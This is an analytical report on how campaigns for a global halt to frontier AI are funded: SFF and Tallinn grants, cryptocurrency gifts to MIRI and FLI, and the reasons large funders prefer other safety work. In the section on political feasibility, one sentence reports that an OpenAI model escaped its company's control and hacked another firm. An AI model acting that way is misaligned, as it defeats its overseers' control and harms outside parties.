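The match may bring MIRI new money without increasing total funding for AI safety. A donor who gives to MIRI because of the match may give less to PauseAI. If MIRI had failed to claim the pledge, Tallinn could have spent the money on other AI safety work, since most of his grants go to that field. However, a match does not necessarily take money from other applicants, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has no fixed total. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that the fund gave $21 million in the first half of 2023, about twice its estimate, and exceeded its estimates again in 2024 and 2025.

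### Grants for pause and treaty work since 2023

Tallinn's money was important to the PauseAI groups when they were new. In the second half of 2023 he was the largest funder of Lightspeed Grants, the programme that helped Holly Elmore set up PauseAI US. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists his contributions through Lightspeed as $88,900 for Elmore's "AI Moratorium Movement", $30,000 for another moratorium project and $20,000 for PauseAI. None of them received a main-round recommendation in later rounds.

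| Round | Total recommended | For halt campaigns on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023, including Lightspeed | $18.78 million | $138,900 | 0.7% |
| 2024 | $19.01 million | $54,000 | 0.3% |
| 2025 | $34.33 million | $1,607,000 | 4.7% |

The share would be slightly higher if it included groups whose research could support a halt. In 2024, for example, SFF recommended $135,000 for a project called AGI Inherent Non-Safety. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Anyone who thinks it can never be safe has a reason to want a permanent ban.

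Some grants that passed through MIRI were not for its campaign. In 2025 MIRI was to receive half of a $593,000 grant as host of the Eisenstat Research Program, a separate research project. Adding this money to MIRI's own grant would overstate SFF's support for the treaty.

In the second half of 2023, FLI also contributed about $1.5 million to four organisations on the list, none of them a halt campaign. In the same round, the evaluators recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to which Tallinn had already given $1 million on his own initiative. Tegmark is FLI's president and a prominent advocate of stopping the race to superintelligence, but the money was for his university group.

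Tallinn has also funded technology that could help enforce a treaty. In 2024 SFF ran a separate $4.1 million round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are devices built into or around AI chips that let the chips' owners prove they are following agreed rules. This is more than twice what halt campaigns received in the three rounds in the table. An agreement like MIRI's would need some way to check what chips are doing, but governments could also use the devices to enforce much weaker limits.

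The published lists probably miss some small grants to halt campaigns. SFF reports that it paid $850,000 in 2024 and $590,000 in 2025 in speculation grants beyond what the evaluators recommended. The groups on the two lists account for all of this money, so SFF's totals seem to leave out groups that got a speculation grant but no recommendation, such as PauseAI US in 2024.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI probably also received its SFF money as a speculation grant, since it is on neither list. The small group is named after a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and it wants a similarly ambitious treaty for AI.

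ControlAI is missing from both lists too. SFF does not publish its rejections, so ControlAI may have been rejected or may never have applied. In 2026, SFF required nonprofit applicants to be charities or to have a charity receive the money for them, and ControlAI is not a charity. Lobbying groups can still get SFF money. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) like ControlAI's American arm, received a recommendation of $772,000 in 2025.

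### The 2026 round

SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Of this, $14 million to $28 million was for a main round with the same three tracks as before. The other $6 million to $12 million was for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which SFF wanted to support more. It planned to announce the main-round recommendations in September and the others by the end of November.

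Halt campaigns could compete for the main-round money. If they got the same share as in 2025, they would receive about $0.7 million to $1.3 million. But SFF changes its evaluators for each round, and the 2025 figure depended on a few people's opinion of one organisation. MIRI has also received Moskovitz's $10 million since then, so evaluators might reasonably think another dollar would do less there than in 2025.

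PauseAI Global needed a grant more urgently because it had money only until October, but SFF might not pay main-round grants until December. A speculation grant would have suited it better, since most groups receive the money within a month of approval.

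## How cryptocurrency wealth reached the campaigns

Cryptocurrency fortunes have paid for a good part of the campaigning for a halt, but most of the donors gave the money for other purposes. The only well-documented gift of cryptocurrency to a group that was already campaigning was a single bitcoin. The large gifts date from 2021 or earlier and went to MIRI, while it was still a research institute, and to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which now spends the money on its own campaigns and on grants to other groups.

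| Donor | Date | Asset | Value when given | Value when sold | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | 2017 | Ether | $1.01 million | Not stated | MIRI |
| The same investor | May 2021 | 3,001 MKR | Not stated | $15.6 million | MIRI |
| Vitalik Buterin | May 2021 | 1,050 ether | $4.4 million | Not stated | MIRI |
| Vitalik Buterin | 2021 | SHIB | $665.8 million | Roughly $390 million to $540 million | FLI |
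| Greg Colbourn | November 2024 | 1 bitcoin | About $90,000 | About $90,000 | PauseAI US |

Ether is the currency of Ethereum, a computing network that Buterin co-founded. MKR gives its owners a vote in MakerDAO, a lending project built on Ethereum. SHIB is a "meme coin", a joke currency named after a breed of dog.

### Why the gifts come in boom years

Someone who sells a token at a profit normally owes tax on the gain. If they give the token to a charity instead, they usually owe no tax, and the charity can sell it and keep the full price. Colbourn, replying to an appeal by PauseAI US (2024), said this let him give about 32% more. The top British tax rate on such gains was 24%. If he had bought the bitcoin for almost nothing and sold it for $90,000, he would have had about $68,400 left to give after tax. By giving the bitcoin directly, he could pass on the full $90,000, which is 32% more.

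American donors who have held a token for over a year can usually also deduct its full market value when they give it to a 501(c)(3) such as MIRI, FLI or PauseAI US, but not when they give it to ControlAI.

The tax saving is largest when prices have risen most, which is also when holders have the most to give. MIRI received its largest cryptocurrency gifts in 2017 and 2021, both boom years. The charity evaluator GiveWell similarly received about $50 million from Buterin in 2021, and it cites that one-off gift as one reason its fundraising total fell the next year.

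Prices can also change greatly within a year. Buterin's 1,050 ether were worth $4,378,159 when he gave them to MIRI, or about $4,170 each. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* lists $718.11 as the lowest price of ether that year, at which the gift would have been worth about $754,000.

A charity that receives tokens has to decide whether to sell or hold them. If MIRI had kept Buterin's ether and sold it at its 2024 low of $2,100, it would have received about $2.2 million, half the original value. It could have made a profit by selling at other times, but a charity that pays salaries every month has good reason not to take the risk.

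### Gifts to MIRI before the campaign

In mid-2017 MIRI announced its largest donation up to then, $1.01 million from an Ethereum investor. MIRI had just hired four full-time researchers, and its work at the time was technical. Buterin also gave MIRI more than $1 million before 2021, much of it in the 2017 fundraiser.

In May 2021, the same anonymous investor made a much larger gift to MIRI, of 3,001 MKR tokens. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5,592,829 becoming available in 2025. Buterin's gift of ether arrived unexpectedly just before the announcement.

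MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) says that Buterin gave the ether "to our research program". The phrase may not have restricted the gift, because MIRI also used it to describe its funding in general. MIRI announced no restriction on the use of the anonymous investor's money.

These two gifts came to almost $20 million, or about 78% of MIRI's revenue in 2021. They would have covered about two and a half years of spending at MIRI's highest annual level between 2019 and 2024, or more than three and a half years at its 2024 level of $5.6 million.

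Because of the donor's annual limit, about $10.6 million of the $15.6 million anonymous gift became available only between 2023 and 2025, after MIRI had begun to shift its strategy towards seeking a halt. The $5.6 million that became available in 2025 equalled almost 80% of what MIRI expected to spend that year, when it published its book and draft treaty. MIRI had other savings, so outsiders cannot tell which dollars paid for which project.

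When the cryptocurrency donors gave to MIRI, Open Philanthropy was also funding it, and for the same research. This weakens the idea that the donors stepped in because Open Philanthropy would not pay for a halt. Their gifts gave MIRI enough money to change direction without first finding donors who agreed with the change. The anonymous investor may have approved of the change, but the 2021 gift is not evidence that they did.

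### How FLI got its endowment

FLI was a small organisation before 2021. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of its tax filings, shows that it raised $482,479 in 2020 and spent slightly less. In 2021 it reported contributions of $670.5 million, nearly all from Buterin.

The creators of SHIB had given Buterin the tokens he later donated to FLI. They wanted to advertise that he owned half the supply, and assumed he would never sell. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to Donate*, a post on the EA Forum, puts his holdings of such tokens at about $13 billion at their peak. In May 2021 he began to sell them and give them away. Besides FLI, the recipients included a fund for Covid relief in India.

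The public learned the size of FLI's share only in March 2024, from Politico's *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024). InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* gives the exact figure, $665.8 million. FLI received another $4.7 million in 2021, probably mostly from Elon Musk's foundation, which gave it $4 million according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022).

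A meme coin's quoted price is a poor guide to what a charity can get for a large holding, because there may be few buyers and each big sale pushes the price down. One reader on the EA Forum noted in *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell* that the meme coins Buterin gave to two other charities fell sharply in value as soon as the news spread. Buterin expected FLI to be able to sell only $10 million to $25 million worth, less than 4% of the gift's value on paper, but by his account it eventually sold about $500 million.

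FLI's own figures are consistent with his. It lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. If that loss was entirely on the tokens, FLI got about $542 million for them. It reported another $150.8 million in investment losses for 2022. If those also came entirely from the tokens, it got about $391 million, but part of the 2022 loss was probably unrelated to cryptocurrency because FLI had moved a lot of money into ordinary shares and funds by then. In either case FLI sold quickly. By the end of 2022 it held only $28,400 in digital assets, so a fall in cryptocurrency prices can no longer do its finances much harm.

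### From FLI to the campaigns

FLI gave away most of the money. Its grants in 2022 totalled $372.7 million and went largely to organisations connected to it. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a database entry based on tax filings, lists $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora does not list the recipients of at least $150 million of that year's grants.

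Lightcone exists mainly to make grants. According to Siviq, a website that republishes tax filings, Lightcone's directors in 2022 were Jaan Tallinn and FLI's president Max Tegmark, treasurer Meia Chita-Tegmark and executive director Anthony Aguirre. At the end of that year Lightcone had $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities. It has since become FLI's main source of income.

| Year | FLI's income from Lightcone | FLI's income from other donors | FLI's spending |
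|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4,250,000 | $624,714 | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | $21,050,000 | $86,620 | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | $45,197,838 | $36,821 | $46.2 million |

Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists the Lightcone payments for 2023 and 2024, and the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* list the 2025 payment. FLI covered most of its 2023 spending from its own remaining assets. From 2023 to 2025, it raised less than $750,000 from everyone else. Without Buterin's tokens, it would probably still be a small organisation, unless it had found another very large donor.

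FLI's 2025 grant to PauseAI Global therefore started as SHIB. The money went from Buterin to FLI, then to Lightcone, back to FLI, and on to PauseAI Global about four years after Buterin gave it. The grant was important to PauseAI Global but made up less than 2% of the $26.7 million that FLI gave to charities that year.

More of Buterin's money has probably gone to FLI's own campaigning. FLI's spending on marketing and communications rose from about $960,000 in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*. In 2025, the year of its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, it spent $5.8 million. FLI also campaigns for less drastic measures, and its accounts do not separate spending on these from spending on its calls for a halt.

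Some of the money may have reached campaigns through a donor-advised fund, where outsiders can't trace it. Lightcone opened such a fund at Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022 and has put more than $20 million into the foundation. The holder of a donor-advised fund recommends grants, and the host charity makes them. The charity lists the recipients in its tax filings but does not have to disclose which fund paid for each grant.

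### Buterin's objections

Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI in a post on 13 March 2026, which Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes at length. He said FLI had originally shown him a plan to reduce all the major existential risks, including AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases, and to work for peace and better ways of finding out what is true. He thinks FLI has since turned to large-scale political and cultural campaigning about AI, which is not what he thought he was funding.

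He also objects to the method, because he fears that political action backed by very large sums can produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends this. His example is the effort to make AI models and DNA-synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. He argues that people can get around such safeguards, so a movement that relied on them could end up demanding a ban on open-source AI, and then helping one trusted company dominate everyone else. He expects that approach to make enemies of the rest of the world.

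FLI's accounts partly support his complaint. Its communications budget grew about sixfold in two years, and most of its public work is now about AI. But FLI has not entirely dropped the original plan. It and Lightcone have given about $16 million to the Improve the News Foundation, which works to help people find accurate information, and FLI has paid for research on the consequences of nuclear war. He says he wanted both kinds of work. The news foundation has received many times more than the PauseAI groups.

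In a January 2025 essay, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin wrote that he would favour a "soft pause" if legal liability for AI companies looked too weak. This would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. The proposal is close to the chip controls in MIRI's draft agreement, though MIRI wants a much longer halt. Buterin's criticism of FLI is compatible with a treaty that binds every country equally, since one of his main fears is that a single company or country will get ahead of the rest. But he might still consider a treaty authoritarian if it restricted open-source developers and gave governments wide powers over chips and research.

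His gift was unconditional, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. FLI fairly presents this as a guarantee of its independence, but it also means that his gift can't count as his endorsement of a halt.

### One bitcoin for PauseAI US

Colbourn's gift is different because he chose a campaign and explained why. In November 2024, when PauseAI US had money for only a few more weeks, he gave it one bitcoin, worth about $90,000, through Manifund. He wrote that campaigns like this were almost the only way to survive the next five to ten years, and that they would work only if they led to a worldwide moratorium. "There's no point being rich when the world ends", he added, and encouraged others with more than a million dollars to give similar sums.

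He also said he was disappointed that all the big AI safety funders still focused on alignment and control, which he did not expect to work in time. For this gift at least, his account matches the claim that cryptocurrency wealth filled a gap.

The appeal raised about $100,000, by PauseAI US's count, and he gave roughly 90% of it. PauseAI US expected to spend almost $300,000 a year, mostly on salaries, so his $90,000 would cover less than four months. It had asked for $150,000 to keep operating until the middle of 2025.

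Colbourn said he intended to give PauseAI Global about as much. If he did, that gift would make up more than a quarter of the roughly €292,000 that PauseAI Global received from donors other than FLI in its first three years or so.

### Tallinn's ether

Fortune (2020) reported that Jaan Tallinn made two cryptocurrency gifts to Faculty AI, a London company, for a programme on the risks of present-day AI. He gave 350 ether, then worth about $434,000, in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins, then worth about $316,000, in March 2020.

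His five-year giving pledge suggests that ether was an important part of his wealth, because the minimum for each year was 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. The minimum for 2021 was $14.4 million, and he gave $22 million. The formula would suit somebody with a lot of ether, because the minimum falls when their fortune does. Using the year's lowest price also meant that a brief boom would not raise the minimum. At the price on the day Buterin gave to MIRI, the 2021 minimum would have been about $83 million.

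The pledge does not show how much ether he owned, and his money also comes from Skype and from investments in AI companies, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a particular SFF grant began as cryptocurrency. The halt campaigns on SFF's published lists received about $1.8 million between the second half of 2023 and 2025, so cryptocurrency could have contributed at most that amount through those grants. Unlike the 2021 gifts to MIRI, this money went to groups that were already campaigning.

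Tallinn also has some say over Buterin's gift. He has been on FLI's board since it began, and he was one of Lightcone's four directors in 2022. FLI used to name him as the one exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. It now describes him as an ordinary member of its five-person board, subject to the same conflict-of-interest rules as the others. A campaign funded by both SFF and FLI may therefore have less independent support than it seems, although SFF's evaluators make most of SFF's funding choices.

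### When prices fall

A group that depends on cryptocurrency donors can't plan on the same income every year. MIRI did not estimate whether the weak markets of late 2025 reduced donations to its December fundraiser, or by how much. A single gift like the one it received in 2017 would have increased the $1.8 million from individual donors by more than half, so the absence of one or two such donors could have made a big difference. The effect of prices is unknown because many other things had also changed since MIRI's last fundraiser in 2019, including what it was asking people to fund.

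The anonymous investor's yearly limit was one way to deal with this problem, because it stopped MIRI from expanding in 2021 to a size it could not afford later. PauseAI US had no similar reserve. Everything it raised in its 2024 appeal, including Colbourn's bitcoin, covered little more than a third of the next year.

The biggest loss of cryptocurrency money in AI safety was the collapse of FTX, an exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, which declared bankruptcy in November 2022. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes him as one of effective altruism's biggest benefactors. The halt campaigns hardly existed yet, so they did not lose a funder. FLI published its letter calling for a pause four months later, and PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI's new strategy all date from 2023. FTX money might have helped them if the company had survived, but Bankman-Fried's support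 for AI safety in general is weak evidence that he would have paid for a campaign to stop AI development.

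## Strategic reasons large funders backed other work

None of the large AI safety funders appears to have published an official position on whether governments should halt frontier AI. Their leaders and staff have said more when speaking for themselves, and some hold views closer to the campaigners' than the funders' grants suggest. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2023 that the world would pause if the decision were his, but he was unsure whether campaigning would produce the kind of pause he wanted.

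### What funders and their staff have said

In April 2023, a few weeks after FLI's letter, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published a list of personal opinions, *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023). He suggested that the US government track advanced chips, license large clusters and frontier models, and require a quick way to shut down a training run, all of which would also be parts of a halt. He deliberately left out a new global agreement. He thought the world needed global regulation but had not seen a proposal he expected to be "both feasible and effective". He guessed that the United States should act first and then persuade other countries to follow, as it had done with its 2022 controls on chip exports.

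Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and still worked there, went further in *We're Not Ready* (October 2023), also a personal statement. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies built very powerful AI soon. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a global pause on more capable general-purpose models, on building the chips most useful for training them, and on research into better algorithms. Development might then consist of pauses and small steps forward for decades. These measures would be at least as strict as the agreement MIRI drafted two years later. But Karnofsky had no settled view on whether he should campaign for any particular policy. He thought somebody should campaign for a pause, partly to find out whether the public would respond.

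Moskovitz was cooler about a pause when he spoke for himself on 10 October 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. He called the effective altruists who want a pause "a particular subgroup" and said he was "not on that letter", presumably FLI's letter of 2023. He also thought AI companies should go more slowly, because he expected a bad accident that would set the whole industry back. He gave MIRI $10 million only a few months later, so his not signing the letter was weak evidence of what he would fund.

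Official statements from Coefficient Giving describe its AI strategy without discussing a halt. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it diversifies and supports work that seems good "across many different futures". It has no single theory of how to make AI go well. Tuna, who chairs it, named three kinds of AI work in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview: finding out what frontier systems can do, developing technical and policy safeguards, and training people for the field. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered policy, oversight and coordination in general, so research on a treaty might have qualified.

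A campaign for a halt does not fit Berger's description well, because it is useful mainly if governments become willing to stop. A funder who diversifies could still want to support one, since it might succeed in futures where safety research fails. Tuna said she and Moskovitz accept that many of their grants will fail, as long as a few are major successes.

Longview directed more than $50 million to over 50 projects in 2025. In its public account of that year, it lists US policy advocacy among the underfunded areas it supported but takes no position on a halt. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors, partly so that it can support ambitious or confidential projects. Its public silence on a halt is therefore weak evidence about what it has funded.

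### Whether a halt is politically possible

A donor who takes the danger seriously can still refuse to fund a halt campaign. They may think the American and Chinese governments will not agree to stop in time, however much campaigners spend, and that safety research, tests of dangerous abilities and technical standards would be useful whether or not anyone stops. On these assumptions, a dollar does more good funding that work than funding a campaign.

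Tuna's general test for grants is consistent with this reasoning, although she was not talking about a halt. She warned that a problem can be neglected because it is hard to make progress on. She looks for a credible plan, people with the right expertise, and a chance of partial progress even if the final goal is distant.

Karnofsky expected little agreement on an immediate pause because some people find the risks far-fetched, some expect researchers to solve the safety problems in time with help from more capable models, and others care more about keeping the United States ahead. He thought all of them might accept a responsible scaling policy, which is a company's promise to stop if its models develop dangerous abilities before it has adequate protections. Such promises could establish the principle that a pause is sometimes right, and regulators could then impose stricter rules. Readers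 of his post disagreed about whether Anthropic's policy made clear when the company would pause and what would let it resume.

Critics of the funders reply that this reasoning is circular. If large donors stay away because a halt is unlikely, the campaigns stay small, which is partly why a halt looks unlikely. One reader urged Karnofsky to support a pause, at least through Open Philanthropy's grants, since he had a lot of influence over hundreds of millions of dollars, and was surprised at how quiet he and the organisation had been since GPT-4 came out. PauseAI expects a mass movement to help other groups' policy work succeed.

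Funders' doubts about political feasibility did make a halt less feasible by leaving campaigns short of money, but it is unclear how much of the difficulty this explains. Money could pay for the lobbyists, organisers and advertisements that the campaigns lacked, but it might do little to change the position of the Chinese government or of an American president who wants to win the race. Some of the political movement in 2026 also had causes other than funding. When Sanders wrote to AI companies to ask for a pause, he cited an OpenAI model that had escaped the company's control and hacked another firm, and warnings from the companies' own scientists. These events are evidence against some funders' assumption that political feasibility was fixed, but they also make it harder for campaigners to argue that lack of money was the main obstacle.

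Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, admits he does not know how to get from the present situation to agreement among world leaders. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he said policymakers in Washington had responded better than he expected once he explained what AI companies were trying to build. He compares today's pessimism with that of the 1950s, when many intelligent people thought nuclear war was inevitable. He also believes *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack, helped persuade Ronald Reagan to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev.

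The nuclear arms example shows that a leader's mind can change quickly. But Reagan and Gorbachev were reducing arsenals that both countries already had, while MIRI wants governments to give up a technology before they have seen the harm. Bourgon's other examples are closer to what MIRI wants, though neither involved giving up anything as profitable as AI. Governments slowed nuclear power almost to a standstill, which he considers a mistake but also proof that they can hold a technology back. Scientists made the genetic engineering of human embryos taboo, even though he thinks tens of thousands of people have the skill to do it.

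A reader of Karnofsky's post argued that public support for a pause might fall once voters learned the details. Voters may like the idea of stopping large training runs, but a pause of more than ten years that also covered hardware could badly damage chip companies, eliminate many jobs and hurt the stock market. Another reader thought the economic harm would depend on how governments designed the pause, since chipmakers could earn money by developing the monitoring equipment.

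### Rivals and partial pauses

Karnofsky worried more about campaigners getting part of what they ask for than about them getting nothing. One country might stop while researchers moved elsewhere, or a law might restrict training runs but not other ways of improving AI. Badly designed rules might rely on developers' honesty, in which case the people most concerned about safety would stop and less careful people would take over the work.

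Karnofsky guessed that one kind of partial pause, an American law against training runs larger than those of 2023, would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no immediate progress abroad. He thought an executive order that the next president might cancel would be bad, but he had little confidence in either judgement. The pause in Sanders's bill is more like the law he described, but it does not yet have the public support he assumed.

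Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case about China more bluntly on 30 November 2026, when he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and said that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026) quotes him in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply for the AI Futures Project, and argues that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. The United States could therefore stay ahead and still not have enough time. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China refused and kept racing, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing the lead.

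Geoffrey Irving defends a similar idea for companies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He proposes that one leading company stop trying to make its models more capable and move the employees doing that work to safety or products. It would resume if its pause did not lead others to stop. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is simpler than first agreeing on a definition with every competitor.

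A conditional pause limits the possible loss but does not remove it. If the American lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a two-month trial could use up a third of it. The company or government would also have to decide, from evidence that might be ambiguous, whether its rivals were really responding. Irving himself says that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence.

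Bourgon would begin with a smaller step than a halt, in which the United States and China each agree to stop companies from openly releasing models with dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking. Either side could easily check whether the other's companies had published such a model. Officials would get used to negotiating about AI and could then notify each other of large training runs and count their chips. He doubts there are 10 or 20 years to do this gradually. The plan partly meets Tuna's test, because the early agreements would be useful even if the final one never came.

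Joe Carlsmith, who left Coefficient Giving in 2025 and now works at Anthropic, supports restraint but sees serious problems with a treaty. In a personal essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) explains that governments can count chips more easily than they can monitor research. As algorithms improved, any chips that escaped inspection would become more dangerous, and countries with little trust in each other would have more reason to fear cheating. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft are meant to deal with this, but they make the treaty more intrusive.

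Carlsmith also expects difficulties when governments want to let development resume. International inspectors would have to judge whether a new model was safe, and might need to see commercially or militarily valuable secrets. Limiting development to fewer groups could give them too much power. These objections apply to particular agreements rather than to restraint in general, and he still thinks countries should try hard to make restraint possible.

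### Whether to stop now or later

Muehlhauser thought in 2023 that being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period mattered more than slowing it immediately. A campaign that used up political support early might leave too little for later. If a pause went by without disaster, people might decide the campaigners had "cried wolf", as Karnofsky put it.

A badly designed pause could also build up an "overhang" of unused computing power and better methods. Suppose governments banned large training runs for two years but did not restrict chips or research. If computing power doubled and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could resume training with the equivalent of 36 times as much computing power. Models might then improve much more suddenly than without the pause. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, concludes that slowing development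 is more sensible than stopping it.

Campaigners can answer much of this objection by proposing a different kind of pause. Karnofsky's ideal version covers chips and algorithms as well as training, and lets development resume in small steps. MIRI's draft restricts research and puts large clusters under inspection. Chips could still accumulate in those clusters unless governments also limited production, so the draft reduces the overhang but may not eliminate it.

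Waiting is also risky, because governments need time to build the means to halt AI development. Karnofsky thought it might take years just to make companies secure enough to prevent the theft of dangerous models. He also thought in 2023 that nobody could rule out a catastrophe from models modestly larger than the best ones of the time. If a thief released such a model, other people could keep making it more dangerous with cheap improvements.

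The case for waiting has weakened since Muehlhauser made it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Muehlhauser wanted to save the ability to slow down for a dangerous period, and this sounds like that period. A funder who accepted his argument in 2023 could now accept the campaigners' argument without changing principles.

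### Whether the risk justifies the cost

Some people reject a halt because they think the danger is too small or too speculative. In a response to Muehlhauser's list, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that the fears behind it "have never even been modeled". He thought building controls into chips would amount to a surveillance society for computers. A reader of Karnofsky's post compared the fear of AI to a warning about an asteroid that no telescope had detected.

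The large funders can't easily use this argument, since they spend heavily on reducing the same danger and Karnofsky put the risk above 10%. They do stress the benefits of AI, and Tuna, for example, mentions new vaccines designed with its help. A more moderate version of the argument would be that the risk justifies a lot of safety research but not going without those benefits for many years.

By a rough calculation, whether a halt would save lives on average depends heavily on its length. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 60 million deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk for 8 billion people equals 80 million expected deaths. A one-year halt would therefore save lives on average if it reduced the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. A 20-year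 halt would have to reduce it by more than 15 points, which is impossible if the risk is only 10% to begin with.

This calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for stopping. It also leaves out the chance that a halt would cause harm. It still explains why someone with Karnofsky's lowest estimate might support a short pause but reject one lasting decades. MIRI's leaders think extinction is very likely without a halt, so they can accept a much longer delay.

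Carlsmith mainly replies that governments should at least be able to stop if they later find stronger evidence of danger. He argues that people who admit a halt might be necessary for survival but refuse to prepare for one have accepted that in such a case "our plan is to die". Preparing would require far less sacrifice than stopping. His argument gives a funder who thinks the risk is 10% a good reason to pay for preparations, but not necessarily for a campaign to stop immediately.

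### Whether the groups are weak or hard to assess

Large funders may also like the idea of a campaign but doubt the people who run it. The funders do not appear to have published assessments of PauseAI or ControlAI that would show how often this happened. Coefficient Giving's general account of its work suggests that it is also limited more by staff time than by money.

The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity work says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from around September 2026, that staff time is the main limit on the work's growth. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing some good proposals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post on the EA Forum, says the whole field has the same problem, because donors want to give tens of billions of dollars but very few people can find and check the projects.

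This puts small groups at a disadvantage. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, Irving's new alignment research organisation, whereas PauseAI Global asked for about $1 million a year to grow. Even if the larger grant took ten times as long to investigate, the funder would give out 16 times as much money per hour of staff time. A protest group's results are also harder to judge than a research laboratory's.

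Staff shortages do not fully explain why larger campaigns received so little. ControlAI's $50 million plan would cost about 5% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving has also learned to decide quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. It tries to help create organisations that it thinks the field lacks, so if it wanted a campaign for a halt but distrusted the existing groups, it could look for better founders.

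Critics can judge some of the groups too harshly from a distance. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, one participant in a PauseAI conference found the group's strategy and message more reasonable than online discussions had suggested. The conference included lobbying training, meetings and a protest. One participant's favourable impression is weak evidence that the strategy works, but a funder could learn a good deal by attending.

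Coefficient Giving also has a reason not to fund some policy groups that it likes. It wrote in October 2025 that advocates benefit from donors who suit their political setting, and that many of its best grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. This might justify making a smaller grant or asking another donor to give, but it does not explain why a group would receive nothing from any large funder. Concerns about reputation may also have contributed.

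### Grants for the tools a halt would need

The large funders have paid for some of the preparations. Coefficient Giving funded the Center for a New American Security and RAND to study, among other things, ways to enforce rules through AI chips. Longview helped develop this field, known as hardware-enabled mechanisms, and SFF's 2024 hardware round served the same purpose.

Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund also paid for discussions between the United States and China about AI and arms control, which are more directly relevant to a treaty than most safety research. The fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each, so some of the money for these discussions came from people who were not especially rich.

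Bourgon thinks inspectors could begin verifying a halt with simple methods, such as visiting data centres. Monitoring through the chips would let them distinguish permitted work from forbidden training more precisely. He believes current chips could do most of this with new software. Stopping an untrustworthy owner from tampering with the chips is harder.

These grants do not show that the funders wanted a halt. Muehlhauser listed export controls and domestic regulation among the uses of secure chips, and Moskovitz has confirmed that his philanthropy was involved in chip export policy. Export controls help the United States stay ahead of China, and may make China less willing to negotiate. Muehlhauser thought some export controls could also help later regulation by keeping the supply chain for advanced chips from fragmenting.

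Coefficient Giving publishes only selected grants, but the known ones suggest that funders were more willing to pay for the means of stopping AI development than for campaigns demanding that governments use them. This fits Berger's preference for work that is useful in many futures. But even the best monitoring system will not produce a halt unless politicians decide to stop. Bourgon's governance team has only six people, and he says a treaty will need many more experts and diplomats who take the danger seriously.

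### After the warnings of 2026

The warnings of 2026 made it much more ordinary to ask for a slowdown. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the speed of development. Sanders described this as a call for a pause button. But Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause".

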